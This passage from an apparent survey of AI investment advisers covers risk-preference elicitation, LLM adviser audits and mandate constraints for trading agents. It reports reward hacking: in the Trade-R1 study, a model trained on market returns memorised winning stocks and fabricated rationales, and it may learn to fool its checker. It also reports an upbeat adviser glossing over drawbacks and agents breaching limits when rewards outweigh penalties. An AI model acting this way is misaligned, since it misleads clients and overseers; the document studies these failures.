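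Earlier experiments had suggested that people with lower scores on cognitive tests are more risk-averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* (2016), Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm and colleagues studied a large sample of Danes and could make the correlation between test scores and risk aversion either negative or positive by changing the choices on offer. This suggests that the low scorers were choosing more randomly rather than more cautiously.

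The remedy is to use varied pairs and estimate k along with γ. In the example, only k = 0.36 and γ = 3 fit both percentages. But carelessness also makes the estimate less precise. Even if the designer knows k and asks 20 questions that are each close to a toss-up for this client, the standard error of γ is about 0.4 when the client is careful and 1.1 when she is careless. With an error of 1.1, her share in stocks could be anywhere between about 38% and 81%.

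### Rating one recommendation at a time

In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) propose an automated adviser that learns from the scores a client gives its recommendations. She scores them one at a time, before each result is known. Unlike the ask-or-act adviser, this adviser doesn't need her to choose a portfolio herself.

They assume a client with constant absolute risk aversion and estimate her coefficient a, which they write as γ. In one of their numerical examples, a stock has a 70% chance of rising by 15% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, and cash earns nothing. The best amount to hold in the stock is then about 5/a. If the unit of money is $10,000, a client with a = 5 should hold about $10,000 of stock. With those numbers, the procedure looks like this:

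1. The adviser tells the client its market outlook, here the 70% and 30% chances.
2. It guesses that a is 4 and recommends about $12,500 of stock. It can present this as a 70% chance of gaining about $1,880 and a 30% chance of losing about $1,250.
3. The client accepts, or gives the recommendation a score and indicates whether it is too aggressive or too conservative.
4. The adviser calculates which value of a would explain her score, and updates its guess.
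5. It makes a new recommendation from the new guess, and repeats the cycle until she is satisfied.

For the fourth step, Wang and Wong define the score precisely as the probability that the client accepts the recommendation. They represent her taste as a spread of stock holdings she would consider, with the most weight on her ideal amount. The adviser's guess implies a similar spread with a different peak, and they calculate the score by comparing the two spreads at the recommended amount. They prove that the score is 100% when the guess is right and falls steadily as the guess moves away in either direction. Any lower score therefore fits two values of a, one on each side of the guess, and the client's remark that the proposal is too aggressive or too conservative shows which is right.

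With a perfectly accurate score, one round would be enough. Real scores will contain errors, so the adviser averages the values of a that all her scores so far imply. After n scores, the probability that she finds the next recommendation acceptable is at least:

1 − (v/n) × (1/L² + 1/R²)

Here v is the variance of the errors in a, and L and R are how far below and above the true value an acceptable guess can fall. Suppose each score implies a value of a that is off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and the client accepts any guess within 0.5 of the truth. The formula then gives 27 as the number of scores that guarantees a 90% chance of acceptance. This bound is cautious, and a direct calculation for the same client suggests that about four scores would be enough.

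The averaging matters most when some scores are unusually inaccurate. In one set of simulations, each score had a 40% chance of coinciding with a shock, such as a health problem, that nearly doubled the possible error. An adviser that used only the latest score reached 99.4% in the fourth round of one run, then dropped to 43.1% in the fifth and 58.7% in the eighth. With averaging, the same run stayed above 97% from the fifth round on.

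When the client doesn't want to give more feedback, the adviser keeps its estimate of a and applies it to each new market outlook. This depends on assumptions that a real client may not satisfy. One is constant absolute risk aversion, which keeps her stock holding the same however rich she becomes. Wang and Wong extend the underlying model to constant relative risk aversion, but they analyse learning from scores only for clients with constant absolute risk aversion. They acknowledge that with richer preferences a score might no longer identify a single answer.

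They also assume that the client judges each proposal by the adviser's outlook, so the adviser can still mistake her private beliefs for caution. If a client with a = 5 thinks the stock has only a 60% chance of rising, an adviser that assumes she accepts its estimate of 70% will infer that a is 7.7. This can happen even if the screen shows the adviser's odds, because she may not believe them.

Finally, the guarantee requires the client's errors to be independent and average zero, so it does not cover a client who is consistently bolder because no money is at stake yet. All the tests used simulated clients whose errors met these assumptions, so they show that the mathematics works but not that people can score investments this way.

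### Models that imitate investors

Research on language models also uses the terms "alignment" and "preference", but often for training that involves no feedback from the client. *InvestAlign* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains three language models to invest as people do when they partly copy a financial adviser. Records of real decisions are expensive and private, so it generates 1,000 training examples from a formula for how such an investor should divide money between a stock and a deposit. The examples cover different levels of risk aversion and of willingness to copy the adviser.

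The researchers then compared the models with people. They collected questionnaire answers from 119 participants for the problem that the formula solves, and from 80 and 44 participants for two harder versions. Training reduced the models' average squared error by 45% to 61%, depending on the model and the problem.

This is useful evidence that a model can act on a given risk attitude. It doesn't show that a model can discover one, because the researchers worked out the participants' risk aversion from the questionnaire and described it in the models' instructions. They also compared averages for groups of similar people, which hides differences between individuals. And a client might not want an agent that reproduces her tendency to copy others.

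*InvestAlign* is the only system discussed here whose developers compared it with people's investment choices, though the participants were mostly finance professionals and students making hypothetical decisions. None of this work trained an agent on clients' own feedback and then checked whether it invested their real money as they wished.

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used 400 personas instead of people. Each persona was a short fictional biography written by another language model. They first asked two small models, Llama and OLMo, to classify each persona's attitude to risk. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. Surveys also find that women are more cautious on average, but a gap this wide looks more like a stereotype and would be a poor basis for advising any particular woman.

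The models did worse when they had to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts while playing a persona. The researchers fitted prospect theory to these choices and found no significant differences between male and female personas or between age groups. Llama's loss-aversion factor was about 0.5, compared with Kahneman and Tversky's estimate of 2.25 for people.

To correct this, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that doesn't need a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and gives each answer y an implied score:

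s(y) = b × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and b sets the scale. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. For a persona labeled "risk-seeking", the preferred answer might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected answer would express caution.

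The training moved the estimates for losses mostly in the intended direction but barely changed those for gains. For personas who dislike risk in both gains and losses, Llama's loss-aversion factor rose from 0.32 to 0.55, so losses still counted for less than gains. Its exponent for gains went from 1.220 to 1.212, and any exponent above 1 means favoring risk. Ignoring any distortion of probabilities, a cautious accountant with this exponent would value a coin toss for $200 at about $113, more than its average payout of $100. No human stated a preference at any stage. The preference labels came from the models' own classifications, so even a perfect result would only have matched how the models classified each persona.

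### Preferences about the news

*FinDPO* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2025) uses the same technique for a different purpose, to train a model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The "preferred" answer is the correct label in an existing dataset, and the other is an incorrect one. The researchers describe this as alignment with human preferences, but the humans judged only the tone of the text, and a language model labelled some of the data. The output would be the same for a client with a γ of 2 as for one with a γ of 6.

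To test the model, the researchers ranked companies each day by the tone of their news, bought the top 35% and bet against the bottom 35%. Between February 2015 and June 2021, this strategy earned 67% a year after trading costs of 0.05%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0. The best competing method lost about 4% a year at the same trading cost.

These returns are probably too good to expect in practice. The strategy earns each company's return on the same day as the news, and some articles may have described price moves that had already happened. The underlying model, Llama 3, came out in 2024, so its original training data may also have included later accounts of how these companies did. Neither problem affects the finding that DPO helped the model label news more accurately.

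### Market returns as a reward

Rewarding the model for making money, instead of using human labels, is unreliable because returns over short periods are mostly luck. Suppose a well-researched stock is expected to beat the market by 0.5% over the next ten days, while chance adds a standard deviation of 6%. The stock will still lag the market about 47% of the time, and the model will then get a penalty for good work.

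*FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026) reduces the noise by ignoring the size of most price moves. A stock counts as a success for positive news only if it rises and beats the S&P 500 by more than 0.5% that day, and the reverse applies to negative news. The model earns 2 points for the right direction and 0.1 for correctly staying neutral. It loses 1.5 for the opposite direction and 1 for any other mistake. *FinSMART* reports cumulative returns 220% better than the strongest competitor's.

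The scoring is deliberately uneven, to stop the model from calling everything neutral, but this builds in a bias towards trading that no client chose. When up and down moves are equally likely, the model scores better on average by guessing a direction than by predicting neutral, unless the probability of a neutral day is above about 53%.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Trade-R1* how a model can exploit market rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news between July 2024 and June 2025, and rewarded it for beating the market over the following ten days. In tests on the next four months, it returned 37.6% in China, compared with 32.6% for the same model without this training, but its explanations got worse. A second language model scored how well the evidence, reasoning and decisions fitted together, and the average dropped from 0.90 to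 0.44. The hallucination rate, which measures invented content, rose from 1.9% to 22.5%.

According to Sun and colleagues, the model had memorised which stocks did well during training and made up reasons for buying them. This worked while the same stocks kept rising. The model returned 12.6% on American stocks, which it had not trained on, while the untrained model returned 16.9%.

Their remedy makes the reward depend on the reasoning. For each decision, the second model checks whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three marks is s, between 0 and 1. With r as the return above the market, the reward is:

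r × (0.5 + s) for gains, and r × (2 − s) for losses

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with none, while a 4% loss counts as 4% with perfect reasoning and 8% with none. Losses are treated differently because multiplying r by s makes them smaller when the reasoning is poor. When the researchers tried this, the model's average mark was 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones.

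With the remedy, the average mark in China rose to 0.97 and the hallucination rate fell to 0.1%, while the return stayed at 37.8%. On American stocks the model returned 15.3%, more than with the plain market reward but less than the untrained model. Results varied by about four percentage points between training runs, so the last two may not really differ.

Even with the check, the reward can reinforce luck, because a lucky gain with a plausible explanation receives a reward of one and a half times its return. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the checker.

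The reward also leaves out the client's risk appetite. In both markets, the plain index had a higher Sharpe ratio than the corrected model. Suppose a client in China could not accept a fall of more than 10%. The index would have stayed within her limit, with a maximum drawdown of 4.2%, and the untrained model would have narrowly done so, at 9.8%. All the versions trained on market returns exceeded it, and the corrected model had the largest drawdown, at 12.0%.

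## Language models that read a client's words

A language-model adviser learns what a client wants by asking about her plans in ordinary language, without using gambles or scores. It then condenses her replies into a summary and recommends investments that fit it. The conversation lets her mention things that no questionnaire covers, but an early mistake will carry through to her portfolio. The model may fail to draw out what she wants, the summary may distort it, and the recommendation may use only a small part of it.

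### From conversation to summary

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested the whole process with 64 volunteers. The researchers needed to know what each client wanted, so they invented three investors and described each in a story of 150 to 200 words. One favours fast-growing healthcare companies, and another wants steady dividends from established firms. The third is a risk-taker who looks for undervalued companies in industries that rise and fall with the economy. Participants played these investors in sessions with four steps:

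1. The adviser, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, asked about topics such as industry and acceptable risk until the replies seemed to cover them all. This typically took about five minutes.
2. A language model condensed the replies into a profile. If a participant had said nothing about a preference, the profile recorded that no information was available.
3. The participant discussed four companies with the adviser, in a separate conversation for each. Some versions of the adviser had the profile in their instructions and one did not.
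4. The participant ranked the four companies by how much they wanted to invest in them, and rated the adviser.

Each story contained three preferences. A human expert who interviewed some of the participants recovered 85% of them, and the model recovered 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The model matched the expert on the healthcare investor and came close on the dividend seeker, but it recovered only 53% of the risk-taker's preferences, compared with the expert's 89%. The expert held only three interviews per investor, so small differences mean little, but the 36-point gap on the risk-taker is large.

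Participants caused some of the errors. Several confused growth stocks, whose buyers expect rapid expansion, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company already earns or owns. Others contradicted themselves, for instance by asking for both stocks that don't depend on the economy and consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying in a recession. When participants were unsure or inconsistent, the model was more likely to record a preference they had never expressed. European guidelines would have a firm contact the client about such a contradiction. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest building a check for contradictions into future advisers.

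The participants also had an advantage over real clients, because somebody had written down what they wanted. But the model was small even by 2025 standards, and a current model would probably elicit more.

### Advice that clients cannot judge

The researchers tested whether the advice helped by comparing the participants' rankings of the companies with a ranking based on an expert's scores for how well each company suited each investor. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With four companies, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

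Participants whose adviser had no profile averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.31 for those whose adviser had one. The average was 0.48 when the profile contained more than half of the investor's preferences but −0.23 when it didn't, so participants with a poor profile tended to prefer the less suitable companies. They would probably have done better with an adviser that knew nothing about them. Judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the participants had a poor profile, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

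Participants didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser without a profile 5.76 for understanding their needs and the adviser with one 5.72. Their ratings differed clearly on only one of the seven questions, which asked whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge.

A second group compared two personalised advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. Its users' rankings agreed less with the expert's (0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious adviser), yet they were more willing to use it again. Takayanagi and colleagues tested the difference in willingness for statistical significance but report no such test for the rankings, so the evidence that people liked the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that it misled them.

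A developer who trained an adviser on ratings like these might only make it more cheerful. The result is also awkward for brokers such as Public, whose terms leave clients to judge whether a strategy suits them.

### One answer that outweighs the rest

Even a perfect profile is useful only if the recommendation depends on it. Nobody knows the right portfolio for each client, so Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured which facts about the client changed the recommendation.

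Ross and Lo generated 1,000 synthetic clients whose details varied almost independently. Among real people, older savers tend to be richer, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age and wealth. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products. For each type of asset, Ross and Lo fitted a *surrogate model*, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's details. They could then calculate how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

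If s is a detail's share of the total contribution, the concentration measure is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = Σ s²

With k details, FC runs from 1/k, when all of them count equally, to 1, when a single detail decides everything. With ten details, FC is about 0.35 if stated risk tolerance has a share of 57% and the other nine split the rest evenly, and about 0.78 if risk tolerance has 88%. FC is informative only if the surrogate predicts well. For the proportion that GPT-4o put in stocks, FC was 0.78 and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation.

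In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon had far less weight, and income had almost none. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more widely, but its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, still relied heavily on risk tolerance. Ross and Lo call this reliance on risk tolerance *heuristic collapse*. It is hard to detect from a single recommendation because the explanation can mention the client's age and income even if neither affected the portfolio.

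Making the models search the web before answering had mixed results. GPT-4o's concentration fell by 65% for cash and savings but rose by 16% for stocks. The effects on the GPT-5.4 family were smaller, and its portfolios for different clients became more alike.

A heavy weight on risk tolerance isn't obviously a mistake, because γ is the only thing about the client that matters in the stock-share formula, and an adviser that followed the formula exactly would have an FC of 1. But the formula ignores risk capacity unless the designer adds it. The retired man who enjoys speculation would describe himself as very tolerant of risk, and most of these models would probably give him a lot of stock, even though he can't afford for it to fall. Ross and Lo base their objection on the suitability rules, which require an adviser to consider such circumstances.

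The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each detail. Age would have a larger share in a sample of clients aged 20 to 90 than in one aged 30 to 40. Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's models, so their figures may not apply to other companies' models.

### The same client on another day

If one answer largely determines the portfolio, any error in that answer carries over into the portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026, using the American households that had answered the same risk question twice. They tested seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

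For each of 800 households, each model received the household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the four-level risk question, and replied with a percentage to hold in stocks. It then received the same facts, but with the risk answer the same person gave two years later.

The recommended stock share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, including people who repeated their first answer. Among those who changed their answer, it moved by 24 to 35 points, which for a household with $100,000 means moving roughly $24,000 to $35,000 into or out of stocks. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the advice differed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of this. Rewording the prompt also made little difference.

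The models should react somewhat to the client's answer, because it carries information about what the client wants. To judge how much of the reaction was excessive, the researchers added a line saying that answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models reacted almost identically with and without the line. The other two, both Claude models, reacted 77% and 89% as strongly without it as with it. Under the true-score formula, a model should react only about a third as strongly to this answer as to a perfectly reliable one.

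By that standard, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large. The estimate assumes that each model's response to the added line shows how it would treat a client whose attitude it knew for certain, and nobody can verify that assumption. The estimate also depends on how reliable the answer is. If its reliability were 0.8, which is a generous figure, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

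Clients under 40 had an average swing of 20 points, twice that of clients aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also allowed them a wider range of portfolios. In a separate test with a scale from 0 to 10, the boldest answer led to about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and about 55% for those aged 60 and over. Poorer households also had larger swings, mostly because they were younger.

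None of this shows that the models advise worse than people do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Matthias Rumpf and others in which one model was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers were. But they also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients, and an adviser who gave everyone the same portfolio would pass this audit perfectly.

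### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy was a one-line warning that about four in ten people choose a different answer when asked again. It reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the swing fell from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the 4.6 points appropriate under the true-score formula.

But the models gave more weight to age than the formula did, and they moved everyone towards the same middling portfolio. Clients who had refused all financial risk now got 22% in stocks instead of 4%. If stocks fell by 40%, such a client would lose about 9% of her money. Clients with the two boldest answers got 6 to 8 points less in stocks than before.

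The researchers also tried adding three answers about everyday investing, such as how likely the client was to put 5% of her income into a conservative stock. This made the advice steadier for most models, but shrank the differences between clients by about as much and lowered the average stock share by 6 to 12 percentage points. The questions were about particular products, so the result doesn't show that a well-designed set of risk questions would fail.

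A human adviser who saw an unexpected answer would ask about it. Bakshi and colleagues tested this kind of follow-up on 200 of the households. They gave the models each client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. In one version, the adviser also asked a fixed question about whether the client had deliberately changed her answer, had misunderstood or was unsure. The researchers scripted the client's reply, which was either that she had misunderstood the statements and her old answer still held, or that she had deliberately changed her mind.

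A good adviser should ignore the mistake and act on the change. The table shows how many percentage points the recommended stock share moved, averaged over the seven models.

| What the model received | New answer was a mistake | New answer was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Both answers and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Both answers, the question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

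The model needs the reply to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change. Without the reply, the warning weakens the model's response to both. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit comes from the extra information.

Bakshi and colleagues describe the test as a best case. The scripted replies were clear, and the models were given the question. No scripted client said she was unsure, although the question offered that option and many real clients might take it. The test also relied on a previous answer, which a new client doesn't have, so a slip on her first day might go unnoticed. The researchers suggest also asking when an answer conflicts with the client's circumstances, but they didn't test this.

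The audit covers only English prompts at one point in time, and it measures recommendations rather than investment outcomes. It also excludes households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, who may be among the most likely to use cheap automated advice.

The remedies also differ in how they treat the client's autonomy. The warning makes the advice steadier by reducing the weight given to her answers so, like the true-score formula, it can overrule a client whose caution is real. Asking her avoids this and takes only a few seconds. The question can still influence her, since an unsure client who hears that she may have misunderstood could return to her old answer, but she would make that choice herself and know about it. If a firm decides to discount its clients' answers, Bakshi and colleagues recommend using a separate calculation that the firm can check and explain, rather than a line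 in the prompt.

### The model's own attitude to risk

When a client says little about risk, the model has to assume a risk appetite, and different models assume different ones. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three models to answer as an individual investor and gave each the brokerage Charles Schwab's questionnaire 100 times. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive and varied the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 both scored as moderate, with Llama slightly more cautious. All three models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

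The models also inferred investors' willingness to take risk from their wealth. When wealth was the only fact given about the investor, average risk scores were between 7 and 13 for below-average wealth and about 30 for above-average wealth. The inference is right for many people, but it would be wrong for the nervous, well-paid thirty-year-old.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports the largest comparison, in which 50 models took five tests of risk appetite, each 100 times. In one test, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times it. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar staked on average, so an agent indifferent to risk would stake everything. Some models did, and others staked nothing. Each model was fairly consistent, and the ranking from bold to cautious stayed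 similar when the stakes were 10 or 100 times larger. But models from the same family could differ sharply, so a firm that updates its model may unintentionally change its clients' portfolios.

Part of the variation comes from alignment tuning, the training that makes a model behave acceptably. Ouyang and colleagues trained five of the models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, each paired with a bad one. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. Each 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

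The effect is modest for a model that starts out reasonably well aligned. If such a model would have put 50% in stocks, a 10% higher ethics score would lower that to between 46% and 49%, a much smaller change than the client's own answer can cause. The effect was much larger for Mistral 7B, which began with few ethical constraints. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the original Mistral model mostly called itself risk-neutral. After training on all three values, 98% of its answers were risk-averse, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

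Caution can also affect an agent's forecasts. When the researchers asked models to predict companies' investment spending from their earnings calls, heavily aligned versions underestimated it. If an agent similarly underestimated stock returns, it would buy too few stocks even with the right γ.

It's less clear that alignment tuning makes today's advisers too cautious. The training was small and simple compared with that of commercial models, and many of the 50 models were small and unlikely to be used by many brokers. The training may also have taught the models a careful way of answering rather than a lasting aversion to financial risk. The models in the October 2026 audit readily recommended large stock holdings to clients who asked for risk. The concentrated portfolios in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper don't suggest excessive caution either.

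### Choosing risk for someone else

Even an adviser that knew a client's attitude to risk exactly would have to decide whether to adopt it. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, who wrote *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, set out three positions, which they take from Thoma:

- *Deferential*: the agent should adopt the client's attitude as far as it can.
- *Required*: some outside standard fixes the right attitude, whatever the client's own.
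- *Permissive*: the agent may act on any reasonable attitude, including its own.

Suppose a client saving for thirty years has a γ of 6, so the stock-share formula gives her 26% in stocks. Her adviser thinks a γ of 3, which gives 51%, is more sensible at her age. A deferential adviser would put 26% in stocks. Under the required view, the adviser would put 51% in stocks if the outside standard were a γ of 3. A permissive adviser might choose a share in between, or decline to take her on.

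The choice could matter a great deal. If cash only keeps up with inflation and stocks earn 5% more, then in today's money $100,000 would grow on average to about $147,000 with 26% in stocks and about $214,000 with 51%. However, a client with a γ of 6 cares a lot about how badly things could go, and she can learn little about that from an average.

Much of the disagreement is about why a client's attitude to risk matters. It may be only her strategy for getting what she wants, such as a comfortable retirement. In that case, an adviser with a better strategy serves her well, especially if her caution comes from a mistake about how stocks behave. Or she may dislike having her savings at risk, whatever the result. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán give the example of an adviser who makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. She has lost nothing if she cares only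 about money, but if she minds the risk itself, the adviser has deprived her of something even though she is richer. They add that overriding her plans without consent needs some justification on either view, because her autonomy may matter for its own sake.

How far an agent should defer to its client's attitude to risk also depends on its role. The same work distinguishes a *proxy*, which represents its user and should act as she would, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose developers may set its attitude to risk themselves. A ready-made fund with a published level of risk resembles a tool, and the client can choose a different fund. An agent that trades freely in her account is closer to a proxy, so the case for deference is stronger.

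Deference still has limits. A human adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. For an investment agent, the most defensible rule is probably to follow the client's risk appetite up to the limit of her capacity for loss. If she seems too cautious, the agent can show her the likely results of her preferred portfolio and a riskier one, and let her choose.

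The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when an agent doesn't know a client's attitude to risk, it should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This would protect a client who forgot to mention risk. But someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a very cautious default in a pension could cost the client tens of thousands of dollars on average.

Deferring to a client doesn't always give a single answer. She may fear both a bad year in the market and reaching retirement with too little money, and the portfolio that protects her from one exposes her to the other. An agent meant to defer to her must first ask which she fears more.

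## Turning a mandate into rules an agent obeys

An agent can ask a private client which of two losses she fears more. A charity or pension fund is harder to ask, because its trustees may meet only four times a year and may disagree with one another. Between meetings, the manager therefore works from the investment policy statement. A short one, for an invented charity with $10 million, might read:

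> The portfolio should earn inflation plus 4% a year over five years. Its benchmark is 60% global stocks and 40% government bonds, and its tracking error must stay below 3%. No company may exceed 10% of the portfolio. The manager must be able to turn 20% of the portfolio into cash within a week. The manager may not borrow, use derivatives or invest in tobacco companies. The manager should invest prudently and avoid undue risk.

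Software can check some of these clauses before every trade, some only after the fact, and some not at all.

| Clause | What software can check | What someone has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation plus 4% | The result, after five years | Which inflation index, and what to do when returns fall behind |
| 60/40 benchmark | The gap in returns each day | Which indices, and how often the benchmark returns to 60/40 |
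| Tracking error below 3% | A forecast before a trade, or the record afterwards | Which of the two counts, and over what period |
| 10% per company | Each holding's share of the total | Whether shares held through funds count |
| 20% in cash within a week | An estimate from trading volumes | How much the manager can sell in a day without moving the price |
| No borrowing, derivatives or tobacco | Each purchase against a list | Who keeps the list, and what belongs on it |
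| Prudent, no undue risk | Very little | Nearly everything |

No agent can guarantee the return goal, however precise it looks. Suppose the portfolio has earned only 2% above inflation in each of its first four years. It would then need to earn 12.4% above inflation in the fifth to reach the goal. An agent that treated the goal as binding would have to gamble to reach it, which the trustees presumably don't want.

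Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. If both hold the same stock fund with the 18% volatility assumed earlier, and bonds barely move, tracking error is roughly 18% times the difference in the fraction each holds in stocks. A 3% limit then lets the agent hold between 43% and 77% in stocks. If volatility doubles to 36%, the range shrinks to between 52% and 68%. A cautious portfolio with 45% in stocks would now breach the limit. The agent would have to buy stocks in a turbulent market to comply, so a clause that keeps the portfolio close to the benchmark can also increase its risk.

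The final sentence is the hardest for software to apply. For American trustees, "prudent" has a legal meaning. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most states have adopted, each investment is judged by its place in the whole portfolio and by the circumstances when the trustee decided. A program given only portfolio weights can't apply that standard. A language model could assess the agent's reasons, but someone would still have to decide how much to trust that assessment.

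### Clear numbers with unclear meanings

A rising price can breach the charity's 10% limit without a trade. If a 9.5% holding gains 10% and the rest of the portfolio doesn't change in value, the holding becomes about 10.4% of the total. One programmer might write a rule that only blocks purchases, so the holding could grow to any size. Another might have the agent sell about $35,000 of the shares at once, and sell again after the next good week. A third might allow 30 days to get back under the limit, by which time the price may have fallen anyway.

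The holding can also be hard to measure. If the charity has 8% of its portfolio directly in a software company and 40% in an index fund that has 7% of its money in the same company, its total exposure is 10.8%. A check of direct holdings alone would miss the 2.8% held through the fund.

Limits set by private clients have the same problem. Suppose a client tells her agent, "Keep employer shares below 25%", and has $24,000 of her $100,000 account in them. She then withdraws $10,000 of cash to repair her roof. The shares now make up 26.7% of the account, so an agent that enforces the rule literally will sell just over $1,500 of them. She may owe tax on the sale, or it may break an employer rule against staff trading in the weeks before the company publishes results.

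Few people would expect a roof repair to trigger a share sale, though the sale is arguably right, since more of her remaining savings now depends on the company that pays her wages. If she has savings elsewhere, the shares may also be well below 25% of her wealth. Her instruction needs to specify which total the 25% refers to and what the agent should do about a breach it didn't cause.

### Penalties, multipliers and hard limits

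Once the designer has settled what a limit means, the simplest way to impose it on a learning agent is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

Reward = return − λ × breach

Here breach is 1 on days when the portfolio exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.05% and the agent expects an oversized holding to add 0.08% a day. It will breach the limit, because it still expects to gain 0.03% a day after the penalty. Raising λ to 0.1% prevents this breach, but not one that the agent expects to add 0.12%. With any fixed penalty, the agent will breach the limit whenever it expects the extra return to exceed λ. The designer could set λ very high, but an untrained agent breaches limits constantly, so the penalties might keep it from learning much about returns.

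The standard remedy, according to Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, is a constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward separate from a cost, which here could be the number of breaches, and sets a budget d for the cost:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty that adjusts itself during training:

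new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The number η sets how quickly λ changes. If the budget allows breaches on 1% of days and the agent breaches on 5%, λ rises until the agent cuts back. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the limit applies only to the average. An agent could comply for three years, then breach on seven days in a row during a crash, when the limit matters most, and still average below 1%.

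Setting d to zero would rule this out in theory, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if breaches never happen. But λ would then keep rising as long as any breach occurred, and training would end before breaches were eliminated. The agent will also face markets that were not in its training data.

A hard constraint removes forbidden actions altogether. One version is projection, in which a separate program replaces the agent's proposal with the nearest portfolio that obeys the rules. If the agent proposes weights aᵢ, the program picks the allowed weights wᵢ that minimise:

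Σ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Suppose the agent proposes 70% stocks, 20% bonds and 10% gold, and the mandate caps stocks at 50%. The nearest allowed portfolio has 50% stocks, 30% bonds and 20% gold. If the program instead scaled up the bonds and gold in proportion, it would hold 33% bonds and 17% gold. The mandate permits both portfolios, so the designer's choice between them affects what the client owns.

Projection guarantees compliance only with written rules, and only at the moment of trading. Price changes can push the portfolio over a limit an hour later. The rules may also conflict so that no portfolio satisfies them all, and the program then needs instructions about which rule to relax. If the agent has learned without the rules, the program may correct it so often that the client's portfolio reflects little of what the agent learned.

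### Training an agent on its mandate

Yıldız and colleagues tried to solve this last problem with a *neurosymbolic* method, which combines a neural network with explicitly written rules. Their agent divides its money every day among ten exchange-traded funds, of which five hold stocks, three hold bonds and two hold commodities (gold and silver). It can't borrow or hold cash. A statistical model labels each day as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis, using signs of stress such as volatility and recent losses, and the limits depend on the label:

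| Limit | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities | No minimum | At least 5% | At least 15% |
| Concentration score | At most 0.35 | At most 0.28 | At most 0.40 |

The concentration score is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.10 for ten equal holdings. No fixed portfolio can always comply, because the agent must hold at least 40% in stocks in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis.

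The method adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = ordinary loss − λ × ln(P)

P estimates the probability that the agent's portfolio obeys the mandate. The algorithm calculates it as follows:

1. Take a random variation on the agent's preferred portfolio.
2. For each rule, measure how far the portfolio is inside or outside the limit.
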